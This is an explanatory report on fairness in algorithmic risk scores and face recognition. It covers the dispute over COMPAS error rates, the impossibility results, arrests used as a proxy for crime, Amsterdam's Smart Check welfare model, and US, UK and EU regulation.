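Three years later, the economist Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that both sides had used flawed data. ProPublica had excluded people it could not follow for two years, but only if they had not reoffended. This left 998 reoffenders in the data who should have been excluded. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

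The correction does not change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. It hardly changes the false negative rates either, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

The corrected figures support Northpointe's reply less well. Precision is 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants, so roughly half of the medium and high scores were wrong in both groups. The gap grew from about 4 to 6 percentage points, which is probably too much to be due to chance. Medium and high scores were wrong more often for white defendants, which is the opposite direction from ProPublica's finding.

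### Why equal precision produces unequal error rates

The two criteria conflict because the groups have different base rates. Suppose a court scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend (a false negative rate of 0.4), and 60% of its flags are correct (a precision of 0.6).

| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 30% base rate |
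|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| All flags (correct flags ÷ 0.6) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 ≈ 17% |

The first group has more wrong flags because it has more flags altogether. It also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

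The same steps give a general formula. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the precision (positive predictive value), FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. As a share of the whole group, correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR). Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

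Chouldechova used this formula to prove that if two groups have different base rates, a score with equal precision in both must have a different false positive rate for each group, a different false negative rate, or both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

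- Within each group, a share *z* of the people given probability *z* really do reoffend.
- The people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- The people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. It can come close only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgment.

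When base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a score that assigns everyone the same average probability. It satisfies them all, but a judge couldn't use it to identify who is riskier.

The theorem does little to justify large gaps between groups in tasks that software can do almost perfectly. Microsoft, for example, removed most of the gap in its gender classifier without making it less accurate overall. Predictions of reoffending are much less accurate, so courts can't avoid the conflict in the same way.

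### Which criterion should a court choose?

Precision matters most to a judge, who knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. If a high score meant a 60% risk for one group and 40% for another, the judge would have a reason to interpret it differently by race. The false positive rate matters more to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants the same chance of release as a similar person of another race.

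Chouldechova calculated what unequal error rates would do if a court gave everyone above the cutoff a harsher penalty. The difference in average penalty between two groups of people who do not reoffend is

(harsher penalty − lighter penalty) × (FPR of group 1 − FPR of group 2)

If a medium or high COMPAS score added 10 days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 2.1 more days in jail than white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants would spend an average of 2.0 more days in jail than white defendants. Both differences could occur even if the scores were equally precise for the two groups.

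Judges may not follow risk scores closely. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that when Virginia judges adopted a risk score, incarceration rates did not change and there was no evidence of a change in racial disparities in sentencing. A high score can also help someone if officials use it to offer support instead of detention.

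False positive rates also have a weakness as a measure of fairness, because they depend on whom police arrest. In the example above, the group with a 50% base rate has 200 people wrongly flagged among the 500 who do not reoffend. If police arrested another 500 low-risk people from that group, and the score correctly rated them all low, the false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%. Yet the 200 wrongly flagged people would be no better off, and 500 more people would have been arrested.

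Chouldechova estimated that equalizing the false positive rates in Broward County while keeping precision equal would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. The score would then miss most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Letting precision differ requires much smaller changes, and she considers this preferable in at least some cases. One way is to use a different cutoff for each race, which carries the same legal risk as separate thresholds in face recognition. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) also found that the trade-off can be large in the Broward data.

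### Arrests are not the same as crimes

Both sides measured reoffending by new arrests, much as the hospital algorithm described earlier used cost to stand in for illness. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending had probably done so without being caught.

A risk score that predicts arrests can misrepresent how often groups reoffend if police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and a quarter in group B. The recorded reoffending rates are then 20% and 10%. A score that predicts arrests accurately will rate group A as twice as risky on average, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. It will also look well calibrated, because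 auditors check it against the same arrests.

Northpointe's defense therefore shows only that a given score meant a similar likelihood of arrest for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's error rates are uncertain for the same reason. If 300 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended, and COMPAS had flagged them as often as the white reoffenders whom police caught, the false positive rate for the remaining white defendants would be about 16% instead of 23%. The true racial gap would then be wider than ProPublica reported if fewer Black reoffenders had escaped arrest, and could be narrower if more had.

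The conflict between the criteria might also come partly from policing. If the true base rates were equal, a score could in principle satisfy all the criteria when measured against actual crimes, but nobody could confirm this without a better record of who commits them.

Zilka and colleagues tried to estimate how much this matters for four other risk scores. They took arrest records from Harris County, Texas, and used national surveys to estimate what share of crimes leads to an arrest in each demographic group. In the surveys, Black and Hispanic men who reported drug offenses or drunk driving were more likely to have been arrested for them than white men. The researchers calculated the number of crimes as

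crimes = arrests ÷ share of crimes that lead to arrest

and added simulated undetected crimes to people's records. When they compared Black and white people of similar age, the same sex and similar arrest records, the Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8% of the scale's range. When they matched people on estimated crimes instead, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0%. On a scale from 1 to 6, 11% of the range is just over half a point.

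These figures rely on simulated crimes, so they are much less certain than the arrest records. The direction of the bias may also depend on the crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that police in 16 US states were generally more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders for assault and robbery, both violent crimes. Arrests may therefore exaggerate Black people's share of drug crime and understate their share of some violent crime. A score that predicts any new arrest counts both kinds of crime together.

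Most tests of bias in risk scores treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime, according to Neil and Zanger-Tishler's *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024). Researchers also use the COMPAS data to test general methods for making algorithms fairer. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) does this but presents its results only as a technical comparison, because the data has no reliable record of who reoffended.

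### Rotterdam's welfare score

Welfare offices that predict fraud face a similar problem because they know only about the cases they have investigated. The Dutch city of Rotterdam gave welfare recipients a risk score between 2017 and 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe how reporters later obtained the model and ran it on anonymized data about residents.

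The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, among other groups. Higher scores for a group do not by themselves show a higher error rate, because an auditor also needs to know what investigators would have found. But the city could not offer any such evidence to defend the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam said it had never tested whether vulnerable groups were disproportionately flagged.

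Over six years, the Dutch national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

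### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers chose which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the software would flag fewer applications and find more of those with real problems.

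Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could also learn the caseworkers' and investigators' mistakes.

The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. The table shows four measures for the original model, from the results that Lighthouse Reports published.

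| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The pattern is the same as for COMPAS. Non-Dutch applicants had a higher false positive rate, but a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch applicants.

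Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly, but equalizing that measure does not equalize the false positive rate. The table implies that about 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. Suppose the city had cut wrong flags to 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, the same share as for Dutch applicants. An honest non-Dutch applicant would still have been more likely to be wrongly flagged, because the false positive rate would have been about 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

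### The tests, the correction and the pilot

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

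The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organizations do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave people with a non-Western nationality less weight and people with a Western one more. Among cases that had not needed investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and needing investigation, and the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

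However, Lighthouse Reports found a larger gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, as expected from the conflict between criteria. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also widened. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that reweighting by migration background would not protect intersectional groups such as migrant women.

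A council of welfare recipients and advocates objected to the whole project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent and a model flags 24 of them and 10% of the others, about four in five of its flags will be wrong. Smart Check screened for any serious problem with an application, which is more common than fraud, but the council's point applies to any search for something rare.

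The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems.

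Lighthouse Reports suggests that the excess flags came from a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the flags but might not have removed the new bias, which nobody has fully explained.

Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, the relative gap would be 22%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The actual error rates may have been different, but a pilot of this size could not measure gaps between groups precisely. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing.

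In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still repeats the city's conclusions from before the pilot, that the model was fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases.

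Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that discrimination can be established only after it has happened. Amsterdam's experience supports testing on live cases, since earlier tests had missed the new bias. But during this testing, some applicants faced unnecessary investigations before the city knew about the bias.

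The process remained unfair after the pilot ended, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

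## From audit findings to rules for deployment

An audit has no legal force of its own, so its findings change how people use a system only if the company or its customers choose to act, or if a legislature, court or regulator makes them. Some of the resulting rules push developers to shrink a performance gap, while others leave the software unchanged but limit how many people it can harm.

### Company halts and city bans

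In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, three companies announced within four days that they would not supply face recognition to US police. IBM left the market for general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it.

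Police could still buy face recognition from specialist companies. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 10% of US police departments use it. British police forces buy mainly from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. A company can also end a voluntary halt whenever it wants.

A city ban on face recognition applies regardless of which company makes the software or how accurate it is, and the searches it prevents can't produce unequal errors. San Francisco banned police use in 2019 and Boston did so in 2020. Portland, Oregon, also bans private companies from using face recognition in public places.

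But a city's ban on face recognition binds only that city's employees. In 2024, the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring forces to run searches that their own cities prohibited. A city can also loosen its ban. New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022.

The documented cases don't show whether facial recognition bans prevent wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine such arrests nationwide by March 2026, too few to compare cities with and without a ban.

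### Limits on police searches

Some states allow police to run facial recognition searches only under certain conditions. Maryland limits them to specified serious crimes and requires police to tell defense lawyers when a search contributed to a case. Montana and Utah require a warrant. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams bars police from putting someone in a lineup solely because the software suggested them.

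Limiting searches to listed crimes or requiring a warrant reduces the number of searches but not the error rate. Suppose 5% of searches for one group and 1% of searches for another return a wrong candidate, and police run 10,000 searches for each group. A rule that prevents 80% of the searches would cut the wrong results from 500 to 100 in the first group and from 100 to 20 in the second. The first group would still have five times as many wrong results as the second.

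The known wrongful arrests show what each rule might have prevented. Limiting searches to a list of serious crimes would probably have excluded the watch theft in Williams's case. It would not have helped Christopher Gatlin, whom police arrested for a brutal assault after software matched him to a grainy image of a hooded man. Officers steered the victim toward identifying Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail. Requiring a warrant might not have helped him either, because police had good reason to look for the attacker and the mistake came afterward.

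Detroit's rule addresses that later stage by requiring officers to find independent evidence before they arrange a lineup. In another case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The rule would have given officers a reason to check the video first.

New York's experience shows why it matters what police accept as evidence beyond a facial recognition match. The city's police send images to a specialist unit, which can reject poor ones, and under their guidelines a match is only a lead and does not justify an arrest. They still arrested Trevis Williams, because they treated the victim's choice from a photo lineup as confirmation. Detroit's rule is stronger on this point because police must have other evidence before they hold a lineup.

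Rules on image quality would prevent other mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists describes a detective who got no result from a poor surveillance image, thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, and searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. The Federation suggests that courts could exclude evidence when police break such rules, which would give officers a reason to follow them. It also suggests requiring police to publish how many searches they run, how many lead to arrests and how many matches prove wrong. Researchers could use those figures to measure whether limits on use reduce errors.

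### Testing before deployment

In August 2020, a British court established a duty to look for bias. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had sued South Wales Police over its live face recognition cameras. The Court of Appeal ruled that the law gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force had breached its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether their actions might discriminate.

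The police force had never checked whether the software's error rates differed by race or sex. The court held that the police had a duty to try to find out whether the software was biased, even though the manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court did not find that the software was biased.

Police then commissioned tests, but not of all the software they used. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory found no difference in performance between population groups in the software that two forces used with live cameras. The equality duty also covers searches of the national custody database, but the public did not see test results for the software used for those searches until December 2025, more than five years after the judgment. The duty left police to decide when and how to test, and whether to publish the results.

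Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has prohibited some uses of AI outright, including the untargeted collection of face images from the web to build face recognition databases. It also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime.

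Other uses count as "high-risk", including hiring software, systems that decide who gets welfare benefits, and police searches of face databases. Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University of London, explains in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) that the Act prohibits software that infers emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but classes it as high-risk when police use it. Software that predicts where crimes will occur is neither prohibited nor classed as high-risk unless it profiles individuals, even though it can learn from biased police records.

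Developers of high-risk systems must check their training and test data for bias, measure accuracy and arrange human oversight. Where appropriate, they must tell customers how well the system works for particular groups. The Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity in order to find and correct bias. This removes one obstacle to disaggregated testing, because developers can't calculate separate error rates without knowing which group each person belongs to.

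These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses named above. Even on the original timetable, they would have applied for only four months, too short a time for anyone to have measured their effect on performance gaps.

### Britain's planned framework

On November 4, 2026, the British government announced that it would replace the mixture of laws and guidance on face recognition and similar technologies with a single statutory framework. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will be allowed to use only technologies that independent testers have checked for bias by age, gender and race. They will also need intelligence that wanted people could be in an area before they use live face recognition there.

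A new oversight body will take over the work of several existing regulators. It will monitor compliance, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using the technology. The government will write one legal code of practice for police and another for private businesses, including shops. The Home Office wants the framework to cover other public bodies as well.

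None of this is law yet. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on November 17 but said they lacked detail in important areas. It is unclear which safeguards Parliament will write into the law and which it will leave to the code, how anyone will enforce the code for businesses, or whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. The answers should come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced.

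The testing rule also needs a pass mark. It could set the largest acceptable gap between groups and require a test big enough to rule out a larger one. This would be better than the National Physical Laboratory's criterion of no statistically significant difference, which software is more likely to meet when the test is smaller.

The November announcement also describes the government's new search algorithm, which police can start using in 2027, as "highly accurate and without bias". That is a much stronger claim than the Home Office made in 2025, when it reported only that the algorithm had no significant demographic variation at some settings.

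### Published audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish audits of some hiring software. An independent auditor must examine the tool within the year before an employer uses it, and the employer must post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

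If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Auditors in New York must also report the ratio for intersectional groups, such as Black women.

An impact ratio can be calculated without knowing which applicants were qualified, so it does not measure a performance gap. A tool that advanced the most qualified men and a random selection of women could have a ratio of 1 while serving women badly. A low ratio may reflect real differences in qualifications. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

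In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18 and the required notices from only 13. This does not prove that the others broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing uses no such tool, has decided its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

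Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The law has produced some public data, but far too little to show whether publication makes hiring tools fairer. New York largely lets employers decide what is tested and published, whereas in Gender Shades the auditors chose which companies to test and published the results themselves.

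### Action after harm

Regulators can also act after a system has harmed people. The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to alert employees to suspected shoplifters. The system produced many false matches, and employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

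The FTC found more false positives in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities, but its case also rested on how Rite Aid used the software. The company had deployed it disproportionately in non-white neighborhoods, filled its gallery with poor-quality images, and failed to test its accuracy or train employees to expect false alerts. As the Federation of American Scientists argues, these were failures of management more than of the algorithm. A more accurate product would have reduced the false alerts, but customers in the chosen neighborhoods would still have faced more of them.

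The order showed that existing law can apply to harmful uses of face recognition, but it came more than a decade after Rite Aid began using the system and three years after it stopped. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the ban now has little practical effect on the company.

People who believe a system has harmed them can sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its screening tools rejected him more than 100 times. Employers are the usual target of such suits, but in July 2024 a federal judge allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim.

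Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The case matters partly because one vendor's tool can screen applicants for thousands of employers, so a judgment against the vendor could change far more decisions than a judgment against one employer. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal data that an outside auditor might not otherwise get.

### The change in US federal policy

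Mobley's case relies on disparate impact, the legal theory that fits audit findings best. It holds that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. A claim of disparate treatment requires evidence that someone was treated differently because of their group. Developers rarely intend a performance gap, and an audit of inputs and outputs can't show what they intended.

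In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as the law allowed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from its lending rules, effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* called this a historic retreat from nearly 50 years of enforcement. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

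On August 7, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring claims based on disparate impact or "unfair discrimination", according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. It also agreed to relax obligations it had imposed in three earlier cases, not including Rite Aid's. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* notes that the agency will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending and use its main statute strictly for consumer protection. The FTC could therefore still bring a case like Rite Aid's over untested software and untrained staff, but a case based only on unequal error rates now looks very unlikely.

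Hiring rules are changing as well. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) hiring guidelines were unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to intent (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The department would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job. If courts accepted that view and extended it to AI screening tools, applicants would find it much harder to challenge those tools.

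Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines. The agency has also voted 2–1 to propose ending a requirement, in place since 1966, that larger employers report the sex and race of their workers by job category. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the agency considers the data unnecessary for enforcement. Without it, however, outsiders would have less evidence of which employers to examine more closely.

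The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, argues that disparate-impact claims punish businesses without evidence of intent and push them to make decisions based on race to avoid liability. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said in 2024 that every district and appellate court to consider the question had accepted such claims in lending. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports both views. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the campaign group Free Press, argues that most algorithms are not designed to discriminate, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination will miss much of the harm.

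Ferguson's concern has some basis, since the quickest way to equalize error rates can be to set a separate threshold for each race. But Microsoft and IBM reduced their performance gaps by improving their classifiers instead, with no loss of overall accuracy, and a hospital can predict illness rather than costs. Disparate-impact law puts pressure on companies to look for such improvements, and the new federal policy removes much of it.

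The policy does not repeal the civil rights statutes or stop private lawsuits such as Mobley's. The FTC acknowledges that its statement does not override state or local law. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict rules against discrimination in lending, so a company's obligations increasingly depend on where its customers live.

### Colorado's reduced law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on discrimination by AI in 2024. It would have required developers and their customers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other essentials. Companies that used such systems would also have had to run risk-management programs and assess each system's impact.

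The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The governor signed a replacement on May 14. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what the legislature removed, including the duty of care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

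The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must notify people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the result is unfavorable, they must describe the software's role within 30 days, and the person can correct factual errors in the data and request a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

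These rights could help someone whose record contains a mistake, but they are poorly suited to finding a performance gap. If software wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants from one group and 10% from another, each rejected applicant will receive the same kind of explanation, and none of them can see the other decisions. The difference appears only when someone compares the groups, and the replaced law would have required companies to look for it.

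Businesses want still lighter rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the final rules will appear shortly before companies must follow them. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw notes that this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 months to comply. The request is reasonable for a small company, though most of the duties have been public since May.

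California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1. They cover fewer systems, because they apply only to larger businesses and data companies and only when software substantially replaces human judgment. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they give people a stronger right, to opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. One exception covers hiring tools that assess an applicant's ability and work without unlawful discrimination. Employers that want to rely on this exception have a reason to test for bias, even though the rules do not directly require testing.

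### Prohibit, permit or rely on existing law

People who favor relying on existing law and better technology can point to progress. The error rates of the best systems have fallen sharply, and companies have fixed some gaps after public tests without any new law. Regulators have applied consumer protection law to Rite Aid, and courts may yet apply civil rights law to Workday. New rules cost money, and lawmakers may write them for problems that the next generation of software will not have. One commentator quoted by the Federation of American Scientists argues that requiring extra confirmation of each face match would probably remove most of the risk of discrimination.

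The evidence on human confirmation is less encouraging. The Federation cites studies in which people missed many of the software's errors, partly because the software errs on faces that people also find difficult. In some cases, the software was more accurate alone than with a human judgment added. Accuracy has also improved faster than equality, and large gaps between groups in false positives remain in verification. This position also depends on enforcement of existing law, and US federal agencies have become much less willing to enforce it since 2025.

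Gikay argues that police should be allowed to use face recognition under conditions that become stricter as the risk rises. Under this proposal, some deployments would need approval from an independent body, some minor crimes could never justify deployment, and anyone harmed could complain to a single office. London's Metropolitan Police arrested more than 900 wanted people in a year with live face recognition, and Gikay argues that a ban would have lost those arrests and the experience needed to write good rules. In Home Office research from 2025, 64% of people supported police use and 11% opposed it.

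Gikay is only partly right that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering evidence. The National Physical Laboratory measured bias with volunteers, which it could have done even if police had never used the software. But Amsterdam found a new bias only when it ran its welfare model on live cases, so advance testing misses some problems. The best version of Gikay's position would be to test with volunteers first, then run a small, closely monitored pilot, and end the deployment if it failed a standard set in advance.

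The benefits need the same scrutiny as the errors. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in about six months and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. The arrests are a real benefit, but the fall in crime may have other causes, and the announcement does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

Supporters of prohibition argue that some uses would be wrong even if the software never made a mistake. Cameras that recognize everyone who passes can record who attends a protest, a clinic or a place of worship, and they do this better as they become more accurate. British civil liberties groups call live face recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Webster, who supports regulated use, also says the technology conflicts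 directly with rights to privacy and peaceful assembly.

Some critics argue that closing a performance gap could do harm by making surveillance look legitimate. The programmer Nabil Hassein made this argument in a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, reasoning that Black people had no interest in helping to perfect a tool that police would use against them. Even equally accurate software can burden one group more if police use it more on that group. Suppose software wrongly flags one passerby in 100,000, whatever their race, so an audit finds no gap. If police scan 2 million faces a year in a mostly Black district and 200,000 in a mostly white one, they will wrongly flag about 20 people in the first and 2 in the second.

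This is a strong objection to treating a bias test as permission to deploy. Before the British government announced its new safeguards, it had already invested £11 million to triple the number of live face recognition vans, and even a perfect result in a bias test would not settle whether that expansion is wise. The objection is a weaker reason to leave accuracy gaps unfixed where police already use the software, because the delay harms the people it wrongly matches. It also does not apply to every kind of AI, since someone whom speech recognition misunderstands, or whom a hospital's algorithm overlooks, loses a service that better accuracy would provide.

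The main harm of prohibition falls on the people whom face recognition would have helped. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and that US investigators use it to find children whom traffickers have advertised online. Investigators can usually check a false match before anyone acts on it, while a missed match may leave a child in danger. A higher rate of false positives may therefore be acceptable in these searches than in searches for suspects.

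Lawmakers can write exceptions for these cases. Amazon's 2020 suspension did not apply to organizations that search for missing and trafficked children, and the EU permits live searches for missing people. Comparing a photo with pictures of missing children doesn't require street cameras, so a ban on live surveillance need not prevent it. An exception for live searches is harder to limit, because a city needs the same cameras and software to find one missing child as it would to track everyone.
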